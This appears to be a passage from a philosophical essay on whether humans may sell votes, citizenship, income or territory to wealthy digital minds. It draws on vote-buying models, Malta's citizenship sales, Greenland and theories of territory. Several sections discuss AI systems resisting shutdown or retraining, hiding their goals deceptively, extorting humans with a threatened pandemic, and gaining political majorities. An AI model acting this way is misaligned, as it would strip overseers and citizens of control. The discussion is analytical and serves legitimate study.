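Freiman expects votes to be cheap, which reassures him because poor people would not receive offers too large to refuse. Two candidates for county commissioner in Dodge County, Georgia, paid between 20 and 40 dollars a vote, even though only 31 of about 11,000 votes separated them. But low prices also make elections cheap to buy. The loser could have reversed the result by paying 16 of the winner's voters 40 dollars each to switch, a total of 640 dollars.

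Control can cost even less than that, as Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows. Suppose 101 people are voting on a measure that would cost each of them 1,000 dollars, and it needs 51 votes to pass. An outside buyer wants it to pass and can see how each person votes. The buyer promises every voter 1 dollar for voting yes, plus another 1,000 dollars if that vote proves decisive, meaning that the measure would have failed without it. Each voter then faces these possibilities:

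| Yes votes among the other 100 | If this voter votes yes | If this voter votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | The measure fails and the voter gains 1 dollar | The measure fails and the voter gains nothing |
| Exactly 50 | The measure passes, and the voter loses 1,000 dollars but receives 1,001 | The measure fails and the voter gains nothing |
| More than 50 | The measure passes and the voter loses 999 dollars | The measure passes and the voter loses 1,000 dollars |

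Voting yes leaves the voter 1 dollar better off in every row, so all 101 vote yes. The measure passes with 50 votes to spare, so nobody's vote is decisive and the buyer pays only 101 dollars. The voters lose 101,000 dollars between them. Offers to just 52 voters would be enough.

But the voters have to believe the promise. If exactly 51 of them voted yes, each of those votes would be decisive and the buyer would owe 51,051 dollars. Unlike a poor buyer, a rich digital mind could credibly promise that sum, which it would never have to pay.

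Dal Bó's result supports a ban on selling votes even when every seller is competent. The voters understand the offer, and each would be foolish to refuse it. This holds even if they are rich. If the measure cost each of them ten million dollars, the buyer could promise ten million and one to any voter whose vote proved decisive, and still pay only one dollar each. Talking beforehand does not help, because each voter gains by breaking any agreement that nobody can enforce. Each voter agrees to be a dollar better off whatever the others do, without consenting to the measure itself. A law against the offer would have left them all better off.

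Objections to vote markets usually concern harm to people outside the trade. Freiman discusses an example from the economist Greg Mankiw, in which a public project would cost three voters, Andy, Ben and Carl, $3 each. Only Andy would benefit, by $8. Andy buys Ben's vote for $4, so Andy and Ben each gain $1 overall and Carl loses $3. Freiman agrees with Sandel's reply that Andy could have persuaded Ben without paying him, which would have been legal and just as bad for Carl.

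This reply does not work for Dal Bó's voters. In his example the sellers end up worse off than if nobody had made any offers, which Tobin's graduate student would have said was impossible. The proof goes wrong by considering one trade at a time. Persuasion is also different because persuaded voters think the measure is good, while all 101 of these voters think it is bad and pass it anyway.

### What secrecy and collective bargaining would change

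Under a secret ballot, the buyer cannot tell who voted yes and can only promise rewards if the measure passes. To be certain of winning, the buyer then has to offer 51 people slightly more than they stand to lose. Dal Bó works out the cost for several arrangements, which for these 101 voters comes to the following:

| Arrangement | Cost to a buyer who wants to be certain of winning |
|---|---|
| Open ballot, with extra pay for decisive votes | About 101 dollars |
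| Open ballot, with the same pay for every yes vote bought | About 51,000 dollars |
| Secret ballot, with pay only if the measure passes | About 51,000 dollars |
| Unanimity rule | About 101,000 dollars |
| Enforceable contracts among the voters | Up to the buyer's whole gain |

A buyer can sometimes spend less by exploiting voters' doubts that their votes will matter. In the three-voter model in *Buying voters* (2024), a person accepts a bribe if it is larger than their loss multiplied by the chance that their vote is decisive. If losses are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 and all three voters follow the same rule, $300 each is enough to buy every vote.

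A legal vote market would make secrecy hard to keep. Freiman admits that buyers who pay people to vote a certain way can enforce the contract only if the sellers give up their anonymity. His alternative is to let people hand over the ballot itself. That preserves anonymity, but the buyer casts the vote and so knows how it was cast.

Even with secrecy, $51,000 would be a small sum for a rich digital mind. It is also only about half of what the voters lose, so a buyer who gains $60,000 from the measure could profit from a purchase that does more harm than good. If the buyers are super-beneficiaries, they might gain far more than $101,000, and a utilitarian could then approve of the result. But 50 of the voters would receive no compensation for their losses, however much the buyers gained.

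Collective bargaining would help more. Before any offers arrive, the voters could sign a binding contract that makes anyone who votes yes pay a large fine to those who vote no. The buyer would then have to cover the fines as well, and the voters could set them high enough to take most of the buyer's gain. This requires money and a court to enforce the contract, though Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties can do a similar job. A human community that bargained collectively might sell a single measure to digital minds at a price that left every member better off. His result therefore counts more against sales by separate voters than against a joint sale by all.

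The unanimity rule also protects the voters, because it makes every yes vote decisive. But it lets one person block any useful measure. Dal Bó considers a compromise in which the group normally decides by majority but can switch to unanimity when it suspects bribery. If the switch needs everyone's agreement, the buyer only has to pay one person about 1,000 dollars to oppose it.

### Selling citizenship

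A digital mind that could not buy votes might try to buy citizenship and the vote that comes with it. Malta ran such a scheme for human investors from 2020. Someone who paid the state 600,000 euros could become a citizen after three years of residence, or after one year for 750,000 euros. Applicants also had to buy or rent a home above a certain value and give 10,000 euros to charity.

On 29 April 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Malta's scheme for selling citizenship broke EU law. Maltese citizens are also citizens of the Union and may live and work in any member state, so the other states had to honour the rights Malta sold. The Court held that nationality rests on a special relationship of solidarity and good faith between a state and its citizens, and that Malta had turned it into a commercial transaction by granting it for fixed payments. A higher price would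 not have met this objection. The Court's Advocate General, Anthony Collins, had advised the opposite in October 2024 because he found no rule of EU law that required a genuine link between a state and the people it naturalizes. The judgment interprets the EU treaties and does not settle whether selling citizenship is wrong elsewhere.

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar objects to the sale of citizenship. She argues that it lets wealthy people become citizens without a real connection to the country, while poorer migrants who have such a connection may wait for years or never be admitted. She also fears that putting a price on membership will damage equality among existing citizens. The philosopher Javier Hidalgo defends the sales. He argues that if a state may refuse citizenship to a foreigner, it may also offer to sell it, since the offer only adds an option. Foreigners too poor to buy it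 are no worse off than if nobody could.

Hidalgo's argument is persuasive about the buyer and the people who cannot pay, but existing citizens have the most to fear from digital buyers. If copies inherited citizenship as children do, one digital citizen and its copies, doubling in number every month, would outnumber 10,000 human voters after 14 months. A state could avoid this by selling citizenship on condition that copies do not inherit it. Hidalgo could accept this condition, because a state that may refuse to sell citizenship may also set the terms of sale.

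Malta sold new memberships, so no existing citizen had to give one up. Digital minds could also pay humans to renounce their citizenship. Most countries let citizens do this for nothing, so the gift test gives no reason to forbid the payment. But in a small country with 10,000 human voters and 4,000 digital ones, paying 6,001 humans to renounce would give the digital minds a majority without anyone selling a vote. The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness offers some protection, because it forbids its parties to let people renounce a citizenship if they have no other. Each seller would therefore need citizenship of another country.

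### Majorities reached by copying

If digital minds can vote, they may not need to pay humans to give up political power. The country of one million humans whose guaranteed income ran short when 1,000 digital minds doubled in number every month is an example. If both groups could vote, digital minds would be in the majority by the tenth month. Every human would still have a vote, and nobody would have broken a law against selling votes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the new majority could then control welfare payments and the system of property rights.

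Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their own voting power with the copies. A mind with 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. They defend this by imagining that humans could duplicate themselves at will. They expect constitutions would then change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

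The rule works best for exact copies made shortly before an election. It is harder to apply to minds that a company designs from scratch, or to slightly altered copies. It could also be unfair to a copy that has lived separately for twenty years and disagrees with the original about everything, because it would have only a thousandth of a vote as a result of a decision it did not make. A fixed share of seats for digital minds would avoid having to trace who copied whom, but each of them would have less say as their numbers grew.

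Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. Humans could then be safe despite being outnumbered, provided that these minds gave the same wish to any minds they designed. But it may be unfair to engineer voters' preferences to guarantee their consent. Shulman and Bostrom recommend asking what we would think of shaping children's preferences in the same way.

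### Power that humans give away

Humans might also give digital minds political power because they think it is right. Some people may want digital friends who value their own freedom, and others may upload their own minds or recreate dead relatives. If these minds asked for wages and a vote, refusing could look like slavery. A court might decide that existing laws about persons already cover digital minds before any legislature debates the question. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected that within ten years of the first digital mind, about a third of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds, not just protection from harm.

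Humans could lose out in this way even if the digital minds shared their values. Most people care about small groups that are expensive to support, but they would hesitate to spend a trillion dollars to give one such group good lives. Digital minds that need very little to live well might see humans as such a group. But they might also protect humans out of gratitude or respect for the law, as people look after their grandparents without calculating the expense.

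If humans give digital minds the vote for moral reasons, the objections to selling it do not apply. People who voted against the change and later generations would still not have agreed to it, and they could not easily reverse it because the new majority would have to consent. But beings whose interests matter have a claim to some say in the laws that govern them, so permanently refusing digital minds the vote would also need a justification.

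### Property without the vote

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems the economic rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, but no political rights. They aim to protect humans and do not assume that the systems are conscious. Under current law an AI system is its developer's property, and a developer who finds that it has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. The system then has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to act sooner. Each side does best to attack first, although both would be better off at peace.

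A treaty between humans and AI systems would not solve this, because a side that had been destroyed could not enforce it. Ordinary contracts are easier to enforce. A human might supply computing power in return for a vaccine formula, for example, and both sides would gain. In time, each side could come to value the prospect of further deals more than defeating the other. This depends on humans still having something to offer, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it could fail if AI systems were short of something humans also need to live, such as energy.

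Salib and Goldstein call political rights "probably superfluous" for this purpose. A government could tax away the property of AI systems that had no vote, but Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and many immigrants already own property and enforce contracts without being able to vote. Few governments tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of trade. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems a right to copy themselves without oversight, which would slow the growth of a digital majority. But they are concerned only with human safety, and they allow that the welfare of AI systems may also come to matter morally.

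Democracies already combine equal political rights, including equal votes, with very unequal wealth. The economist Arthur Okun, in a chapter posted by Brookings (2016), called this the "double standard of a capitalist democracy", in which some people's pets eat better than other people's children. The secret ballot and bans on vote sales help stop the rich from buying votes. It is harder to stop them from funding campaigns, buying newspapers or threatening to move their business abroad, and Walzer's worry about dominance is largely about this kind of power.

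Influence may also be cheap. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received political benefits worth roughly 10,000 times what they had spent. The groups might have received some of these benefits anyway, so the true return was probably lower. But a digital mind with even a modest income could afford to spend as much.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AI systems to invest in political influence. Since such an investment may do no visible harm at first, they would base the penalty on how much power the system stood to gain. This might work while digital minds were a small part of the economy, as foreign companies usually are. If digital minds came to pay most of a country's taxes, legislators might follow their wishes even without bribes.

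Legislators could also repeal the ban. They usually vote in public, so a buyer can check who has earned a bribe, but voters can also see whom to punish. Suppose that each of 101 legislators would lose 1,000 dollars if a bad law passed, and that each one who supported it would lose votes worth another 5,000 dollars. In Dal Bó's model, a buyer who wanted to be certain of the result would have to pay about 306,000 dollars instead of 101. This protection fails if the buyer can also win over the voters, for instance by promising a new hospital to any district whose member casts a decisive vote. The districts would then be in the same position as the 101 voters, and the buyer might get the law without having to build any hospitals.

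## Territory: selling land, and selling the right to govern it

Digital minds that could not buy votes or laws could still buy the land where those laws apply. People sell land every day and few object, but territory involves three different rights, and buying one does not give the buyer the others.

The owner of a plot may use it, keep others off it and sell it. Residents may also have a right to keep living in a place, which philosophers call a right of occupancy. A tenant who has spent fifty years in a valley can have this right without owning anything there. Jurisdiction is the right to make and enforce law over an area, including laws on what owners may build and how much tax they pay. This right belongs to a state or, on many accounts, to the people the state represents.

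In 2012 the software billionaire Larry Ellison bought about 98 per cent of Lanai, a Hawaiian island with some 3,000 residents. The purchase gave him no power to make law, because the state of Hawaii and Maui County still govern the island and the residents still vote. But he may be both landlord and employer to a resident who speaks against one of his projects at a county hearing.

### What jurisdiction is worth once the land is sold

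Suppose digital minds want to buy all 1,000 plots in a valley, and each plot would produce energy worth 50,000 dollars a year. A buyer who wants a 5 per cent return would pay 1 million dollars for an untaxed plot. If the human community keeps jurisdiction and taxes the yield at 20 per cent, the owner keeps 40,000 dollars a year and the plot is worth only 800,000. The power to levy that tax is therefore worth 200,000 dollars a plot, or 200 million for the valley. A careful buyer would offer even less for the land, because the humans could raise the tax later. Digital minds would have good reason to bid high for jurisdiction as well as land.

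This assumes that the humans can still collect the tax. If the former owners rent houses in the valley and stay, they can staff the courts and the tax office. If they all leave, they will be governing a place where none of them lives and where the digital residents have no say. That would look much like colonial rule, and the residents could reasonably ask to govern themselves. Buying every plot does not transfer jurisdiction, but the humans lose most of their claim to keep it if none of them stays. A community that wanted to sell its fields and go on governing would need to keep enough homes out of the sale, with secure tenancies, for a human population to remain.

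### Kant's ban on acquiring states

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that no independent state, large or small, may be acquired by another through inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. He was thinking partly of European dynasties that gained countries by marriage. He held that a state is a society of human beings, which only that society may command or dispose of, and not a possession like the ground it stands on. He compared a state to a tree with its own roots, and said that grafting it onto another state ends its existence as a moral person and makes it a thing.

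Kant forbids giving states away as well as buying them, so he objects to the transfer itself rather than to the payment. His reasoning does not rule out ordinary land sales, because he accepts that land can be owned.

It is less clear whether Kant's rule stops a people from selling its own state. If a society alone may dispose of itself, perhaps it may do so for a price, and the rule only prevents rulers from selling their subjects. But the comparison with the tree suggests that a sale ends the state's existence as a moral person, no matter who decides to sell. Kant also denied that anyone could contract into slavery, because a person without rights could no longer be a party to the contract.

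Whether such a sale is acceptable may depend largely on the political status the sellers would have afterward. If humans merged their country with a larger one and received equal votes there, they would exchange one share in self-government for another, but if they became subjects of a digital state without votes, they would be closer to Kant's slave. They would then have no standing to hold the buyer to the bargain.

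### Plans that depend on a place

Kant's argument does not explain why people need to stay in one valley rather than move to another. Anna Stilz's *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) argues that people build their lives around plans that depend on where they live. A woman may farm soil she has come to know over thirty years, sing in the village choir and look after her father two doors away. Moving her would disrupt all of this, even if the new house were just as good. Stilz concludes that people who settled somewhere without wronging anyone have a right to stay there and to use the place for their social, cultural and economic practices. She treats jurisdiction separately, holding that a state has it only if it protects basic rights and reflects its people's shared will to govern themselves.

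In *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015), Margaret Moore gives groups a larger role. She argues that individuals have a right of residency, and that groups have a right to occupy the places their shared way of life depends on. She assigns jurisdiction to a people, meaning a group with a common political identity, a history of cooperation and the ability to maintain political institutions.

Stilz's argument, like Goodin's, concerns people who are forced to change their plans. It therefore counts heavily against compensated takings but hardly at all against one farmer who decides to sell, since people move by choice all the time, often for better pay, and make new plans when they arrive. Moore's group right adds a reason to worry about many sales at once, because the choir and the village council may not survive them, and the people who wanted to stay would then lose both.

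On this argument, place also matters more to most humans than to most digital minds. A program runs equally well in any building with power, cooling and a good connection. If digital minds can get the same energy from an empty desert, even a utilitarian should send them there before buying out the choir. This reason for leaving the choir where it is weakens as the deserts fill up.

### A market in sovereign control

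Blocher and Gulati (2017), in *A Market for Sovereign Control*, argue that many regions are in the wrong nation, meaning that their people believe they would be safer, happier and richer under different leaders. The people who most need to emigrate or vote their government out often cannot. Blocher and Gulati want international law to make it easier to change borders through deals that the inhabitants consent to.

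Knop explains in *A Market for Sovereignty?* that states have traditionally had a power, much like an owner's, to hand over territory whatever its inhabitants wanted. Blocher and Gulati's proposal would make such transfers less like a sale of property, while making secession more like a sale. When Denmark sold its West Indian islands to the United States in 1917 for 25 million dollars in gold, voters in Denmark approved the sale in a referendum, but the islanders had no official vote. Under the proposal, the sale would have required the islanders' consent.

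Sovereignty over a region can be sold without the consent of everyone affected. In *Friendly and Hostile Deals in the Market for Sovereign Control*, Coyle (2017) calls such deals hostile, and calls a deal friendly if everyone affected consents. The state that would lose the region is the party most likely to resist a hostile deal. In *Transferable Sovereignty* (2020), Blocher and Gulati ask whether an oppressed region should have a right to leave, perhaps at a price, before the abuse reaches the level of genocide. They start with the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as a private possession until he had to give it up to the Belgian state in 1908. The sale ended Leopold's rule, but nobody asked the Congolese. It also shows that paying for a region's freedom can reward the oppressor, because Belgium paid Leopold 50 million francs.

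Gelpern (2017), in *Cinderella Sovereignty*, suspects that trading sovereignty would cause more suffering than the present system, partly because there would be no meaningful market and so the trade would not discipline oppressors. Weidemaier (2017), in *A (Very Thin) Market for Sovereign Control*, also doubts that there would be much of a market. Digital minds might remove this difficulty. If hundreds of rich digital communities were looking for sites, a human region could ask for competing offers and bargain over its future rights as well as the price. Weidemaier begins with a bleaker possibility from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, in which states have become franchises that license sovereignty over small pockets of land.

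Requiring the inhabitants' consent protects humans only while humans are the majority. Digital minds could buy land, move in, become the majority, and then win a vote on jurisdiction, which would formally satisfy Blocher and Gulati's condition. A treaty could prevent this by giving the vote only to people who lived in the region before the purchases began, or by requiring separate majorities of humans and digital minds. But the first rule could not be permanent, because the eligible voters would dwindle and eventually all die.

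A majority can also be narrow. Newfoundland was a self-governing dominion until 1934. Close to bankruptcy, it then gave up its legislature and accepted rule by a commission appointed in London, in return for help with its debt. In 1948, 52 per cent of voters chose to join Canada and 48 per cent chose to govern themselves again. Joining gave the islanders votes in Canadian elections, which buyers of a human territory might not offer, but nearly half of the voters lost the separate country they had wanted to restore.

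### The Black Hills

The Sioux have refused payment for their land for more than four decades. In an 1868 treaty, the United States reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for their undisturbed use and agreed that no later cession would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. After prospectors found gold, the government offered $6 million for the hills in 1875, but the Sioux turned it down. Congress then cut off the rations they depended on to make them give up the land. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the hills anyway in 1877.

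In 1980 the Supreme Court held that this was a taking for which the government owed compensation. The award was 17.1 million dollars, the estimated value of the land in 1877, plus 5 per cent simple interest for 103 years, which made about 105 million in all. The Sioux tribes refused it and asked for the land. The money has stayed in a government account, where interest has raised it to more than a billion dollars.

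Accepting the money would end the Sioux's legal case for the hills, because the law on such claims treats payment as a full discharge of the government's liability. Radin argues that payment for a wrong can be redress and not a price, and on that view the Sioux might take the money and still say the hills are theirs. A community that lost its territory to digital minds would do better if the law let it accept damages without giving up its claim to return.

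The refusal is impressive because many Sioux are very poor, but it is weaker evidence that no sum would be enough. If 100,000 people shared a billion dollars, each would receive $10,000, and a digital buyer might offer each a thousand times as much. The tribes also decide collectively, so some members may want the money now but be unable to take their share.

### Payments to Greenlanders

In early 2026, US officials discussed paying individual Greenlanders to persuade them to secede from Denmark and potentially join the United States, according to RTÉ's *Trump administration mulls payments to sway Greenlanders to join US*, which carried a Reuters report. The lump sums discussed ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 dollars per person. At the highest figure, paying all 57,000 Greenlanders would have cost almost 6 billion dollars. It was unclear what they would have had to do in return. One possibility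 was to vote for independence and then for a compact of free association, under which the US military can operate freely in a country and Washington provides services such as defense and mail delivery.

Greenland's mining minister, Naaja Nathanielsen, rejected a US purchase. "We want collaboration. We don't want to be Americans," she told Deutsche Welle (Beardsley 2026, *Greenland minister rejects US overtures to buy the territory*). Seven European governments, including Denmark's, said that only Greenland and Denmark could decide matters concerning their relations. Surveys had already found that most Greenlanders were open to leaving Denmark but did not want to join the United States.

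The sums were less generous than they sound, because independence could have ended Denmark's annual subsidy to Greenland, which is roughly 600 million dollars, or a little over 10,000 dollars per resident. The lowest payment would have replaced that subsidy for about a year and the highest for nearly ten. The White House also said military intervention was possible, which would have made any offer closer to a forced transfer with compensation than to a voluntary sale.

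The three governments eventually agreed on military access. On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump and the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers signed a security agreement in New York. Sutherland (2026) notes in *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* that it stops short of the American takeover Trump had called for. In the preamble, the parties reaffirm Danish sovereignty and recognize Greenlanders as a people with a right to self-determination (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*).

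Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to Eye on the Arctic's *Greenland's parliament backs security deal hashed out with Denmark, Trump administration* (2026). The Danish parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, and only a formal notification to Washington remained before it could take effect. According to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026), the agreement allows the United States to expand its existing base, set up "defense areas" at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and add others later.

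The United States thus gained the use of sites without owning the island or governing its people. Digital minds that wanted room for solar panels and data centres might accept a similar arrangement. But rights of use can also limit jurisdiction. The agreement would still apply if Greenland became independent, so a future Greenlandic state would begin with foreign bases it had not invited. The threats before the agreement also make it hard to say how freely Greenland consented. Nathanielsen, by then a member of the Danish parliament, said she was relieved, but The Jerusalem Post's *Greenland residents still distrustful of Donald Trump despite military deal* found that relief had not led residents to trust him.

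### Walzer on White Australia

So far the humans have been free to refuse. In the chapter on membership in *Spheres of Justice*, Walzer discusses a case in which a people may not keep all its land to itself. The case is White Australia, the policy under which Australia kept out nearly all non-European immigrants for most of the twentieth century. Walzer thinks a political community may normally choose whom to admit, but he takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that people who need land to live have a claim on those who have more land than they need.

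Walzer argues that if Australia really had surplus land, it had to either give some to needy strangers and stay homogeneous, or keep the land and admit them. "White Australia could survive only as Little Australia," he writes. He adds that the white settlers' own title to the empty spaces rested on little more than having claimed them and enforced the claim against the Aboriginal population.

Digital minds in need would give humans an easier choice than Walzer's strangers do, because the strangers need somewhere to live. A digital mind about to be switched off for lack of power needs electricity and a machine to run on. A human country could send the electricity through a cable, or lease a few square kilometres of desert for a data centre, without giving up jurisdiction or changing who its citizens are, at least at first.

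The duty is owed to those in need, so a super-beneficiary with a billion dollars has no claim. It could still require a country to give up a lot of land, because rich minds could make enough poor copies to fill any amount of spare land. The Asian families who wanted land in Australia, by contrast, had not had children in order to claim it. A country could require a bond from anyone who makes a copy, as it might to protect a guaranteed income, and keep its spare land for minds that are in need for other reasons.

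The two sides would also disagree about what counts as surplus. Hobbes thought that settlers in a thinly peopled country must not exterminate the inhabitants but could make them live closer together. By that standard, digital minds could call every garden surplus because its owners could live in a tower block. A better test, from Stilz and Moore, is whether people's plans and institutions depend on the land. But humans could abuse this test by claiming a deep attachment to every sunny desert. A record of how people had actually used the land over the previous generation would be harder to manipulate, if it included uses an outsider might miss, such as seasonal grazing or pilgrimage. Settlers in Australia called land empty that Aboriginal peoples had used for tens of thousands of years.

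### Sharing the surplus and keeping the rest

A duty to share surplus land is compatible with a ban on buying all of a country's land. Suppose a country has 1,000 square kilometres, of which its people use 600. The ban protects those 600, while the duty applies to the other 400, and only as far as others need it. A cap on purchases could help the country carry out its duty, because without one the richest digital minds might buy the spare 400 before those in need could ask for any.

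The duty also limits what humans may charge. If humans owe a site to minds that will otherwise stop running, they should not auction it to those minds for everything the minds have. That would be a desperate exchange in Walzer's sense, with the humans as the stronger party.

The duty and the ban conflict only when the needy minds require more than the surplus. Walzer's duty does not extend beyond the surplus, so some digital minds then go without power while humans keep their villages. A utilitarian would call this indefensible at a ratio of 120 to 1. Someone who accepts Stilz's argument can reply that the villagers' right to stay does not weaken as the number of claimants grows, though this reply is harder to accept if the claimants did nothing to cause their own need.

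Humans who leased out the surplus land might not be able to take it back simply by ending the lease. Digital minds that had run on a site for fifty years might have built institutions there that they could not easily move, and Stilz's argument would then give them a right to stay as well.

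## Whether any claim holds at every price

People who say they would not sell their homeland or their vote at any price may mean that no sum could persuade them, or that no sum could make the sale right. Someone can believe the latter while admitting that a hundred million dollars would be very tempting.

The price of an entitlement also differs from what is at stake in selling it. The price goes to the seller, but the stakes include everything anyone gains or loses, such as the energy that keeps a digital mind running. Even if no price can remove the objection to a sale, the objection might be outweighed if enough minds would die without the sale.

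### What a higher offer changes

Raising the price can answer a complaint about exploitation. In the example of the farmer's field, an offer worth 5 units of well-being left the farmer 4 units better off and the digital minds 90. Tripling the offer to 15 units would leave the farmer 14 units better off and the digital minds 30, because each unit they give the farmer lowers their own well-being by 6.

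A higher price answers only part of the objection that sellers act from need. A starving farmer is no more able to refuse ten million dollars than ten thousand, so the higher offer doesn't make the choice freer. But a farmer who receives ten million will probably not starve later, and much of the worry about needy sellers is about what happens to them after the sale.

A higher offer usually makes dominance worse. Suppose a digital mind with 10 trillion dollars wants to control a country of 10,000 voters. Offering them 1,000 dollars each might attract a fifth of them, and offering 100 million each might attract nearly all. The sellers could use their combined total of about 1 trillion dollars to finance newspapers and lawsuits against the buyer, but the buyer would still have nine times as much money and the power to tax theirs away.

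| Objection to the sale | Effect of a higher offer |
|---|---|
| The seller is in need | Weaker, if the money lasts |
| The buyer exploits the seller | Weaker |
| The seller does not understand the terms | Unchanged, or stronger if the sum makes people careless |
| Selling corrupts the good | Unchanged |
| The seller will depend on the buyer's goodwill | Unchanged, unless the seller keeps some power over the buyer |
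| The sale harms the neighbours | Stronger, because more people sell |
| The buyer's money dominates other spheres | Usually stronger |

The first two rows cover most objections to selling a field or an income, while most of those to selling political standing are in the lower rows.

### The seller's freedom

Suppose a seventy-year-old widower has not voted for thirty years. Digital minds offer him a treatment that would give him twenty more healthy years, along with food and housing for life, in return for his vote and his guaranteed income. He understands the terms and wants to accept. A law against the sale would deny him those twenty years to protect a vote he never uses and an income he would no longer need.

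A law is paternalistic if it restricts people for their own good. John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all such laws for competent adults but made an exception for slavery contracts, because people who sell themselves give up every later choice. The widower would keep most of his choices, so Mill's exception hardly applies to him.

The ban on selling his vote is justified for a different reason: his neighbours would have to live under laws the buyer helped make. In Dal Bó's model, even the sellers end up worse off. The ban on selling his income is harder to defend, since the usual worry is that his neighbours will have to feed him, and the buyers have promised to do that. A legislature could reasonably let him sell his income, perhaps after a judge checks the terms, and still forbid him to sell his vote.

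Blocking a sale may also greatly harm the buyers. Shulman and Bostrom expect that competition could lead owners to erase obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. The erased minds might be mentally adult and able to live for centuries, but have existed for only a short time. At the illustrative ratio of 120 to 1, the energy that sustains one human for a year would sustain 120 of these minds for another year. Walzer and Satz did not have to weigh such losses, because the rich buyers they had in mind would survive a refusal.

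### The case for trading with AIs

Some writers think humans would be safest if AIs could own property and trade with humans. Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AIs with goals of their own will hide those goals if humans can shut them down or modify them at will. Humans would have to watch them constantly, and the AIs would have a reason to become better at deception. In his example, an AI that wants only paperclips and can legally earn money would do better to buy paperclips openly than to steal them and risk being shut down.

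Assadi asks in *The case for AI property rights* why the other 49 American states do not seize all the private property in Alaska, which is worth roughly a trillion dollars. They could change the Constitution, and they would win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. He told the podcast host Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that Russian industrial output fell by 80 per cent after the Bolsheviks confiscated factories and land, though war must have caused some of the fall.

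Assadi thinks that AIs with savings would leave human property alone for the same reason. Filan objected that AIs could exclude whoever no longer produces anything useful. Assadi replied that newer AIs will eventually make every AI obsolete, so none of them should want that rule. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he does not assume that AIs will want to buy anything from humans, who could live entirely on rents and dividends. He accepts that the argument fails if a single AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else combined.

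Dwarkesh Patel also expects AIs to outcompete humans, and thinks that what humans keep will depend on whether present laws, contracts and property rights survive. He compares humans to retirees. An American with a six-figure salary passes about a fifth of it to old people, mainly because obeying the law is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that only a radical break could avert them. Property rights, free contract and democracy made industrial societies richer and steered them away from the worst outcomes. But those societies also limited what people could sell, with laws on working hours and bans on buying votes.

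Barnett, Assadi and Patel write mainly about what AIs should be free to own and do, and do not discuss whether humans should be free to sell their votes, their guaranteed incomes or the right to govern their territory. Patel warns that AIs might leave if humans taxed them at 99 per cent or forbade them to work, but a ban on buying votes is a much lighter burden, and companies already operate under one.

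Patel's plan may even require such a ban, because it relies on governments that tax AIs and pay humans an income. A reader commenting on his post argues that this arrangement will probably last only if humans keep a great deal of political influence, and that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power.

Assadi's argument applies when humans' property is seized, but not when they sell it. An AI that sees humans being robbed has reason to worry about its own savings, but seeing them sell everything they own gives it no such reason.

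### When refusing is costly

Free trade protects a seller only if the seller can safely refuse. Assadi told Filan that President Thomas Jefferson hoped to obtain most of a tribe's land by offering ploughs and training in modern farming in return, on the theory that modern farmers would need perhaps a tenth of it. Assadi called this a "semi-coerced sale" and said that it was economically rational, but did not claim that it was just. The Cherokee took up modern farming, and Andrew Jackson's government still took their land.

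A reader commenting on Barnett's post takes the worry further by imagining an AI that could profit from secretly starting a pandemic. Humans agree to double its wealth if it does not. Both sides prefer this deal to the pandemic, but it is extortion, and the AI can return five minutes later with a higher demand. Eventually, humans might accept a painless death to avoid a painful war. Barnett replied that antisocial strategies usually fail because laws and customs punish them. His reply is fair while humans can still enforce the law, but not after they have sold control of it.

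A ban on selling can help people under this kind of pressure. If no court will recognize the sale of a vote, a buyer has less reason to threaten someone into selling, though the ban will not stop a buyer who does not need courts.

### When enough is at stake

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Alexander and Moore, in *Deontological Ethics*, describe two plausible ways for them to handle cases where obeying a moral rule would lead to disaster. An absolutist obeys the rule anyway. A threshold deontologist obeys it until the consequences become bad enough, and then chooses the act with the better results. For example, it might be wrong to torture one innocent person to save two lives but permissible to save a thousand.

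The threshold can be fixed at the same level for every rule, or it can slide, rising with the seriousness of the wrong. On a sliding scale, it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than on a baby.

Only an absolutist can say that a human claim holds whatever is at stake. Other deontological views let a claim be overridden once the gain passes some threshold, and super-beneficiaries might eventually pass any threshold, depending on how one measures what they gain. Suppose 500 villagers may be forced to sell their land once this would produce a million extra years of good life. The energy that sustains the villagers for a year could sustain digital minds for a combined 60,000 years of life, so the gain would reach the threshold in about seventeen years. If the threshold were instead 1,000 years gained for every year lost, the digital minds would never reach it, because they would gain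 only 120 years for every year lost, however long they stayed.

A fixed total can also be abused. Alexander and Moore report a puzzle in which the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold for killing an innocent person to save them. It might then be permissible to endanger one more person so that the killing becomes permissible. Digital minds could do something similar by making copies that will run out of power unless they get the village. A sensible threshold would not count needs that the claimants had created for this purpose.

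It also would not treat every missed benefit as a disaster. The standard examples involve people who will die. Digital minds about to lose electrical power are in that position, but minds not yet created are in it only if failing to create a good life is as bad as ending one.

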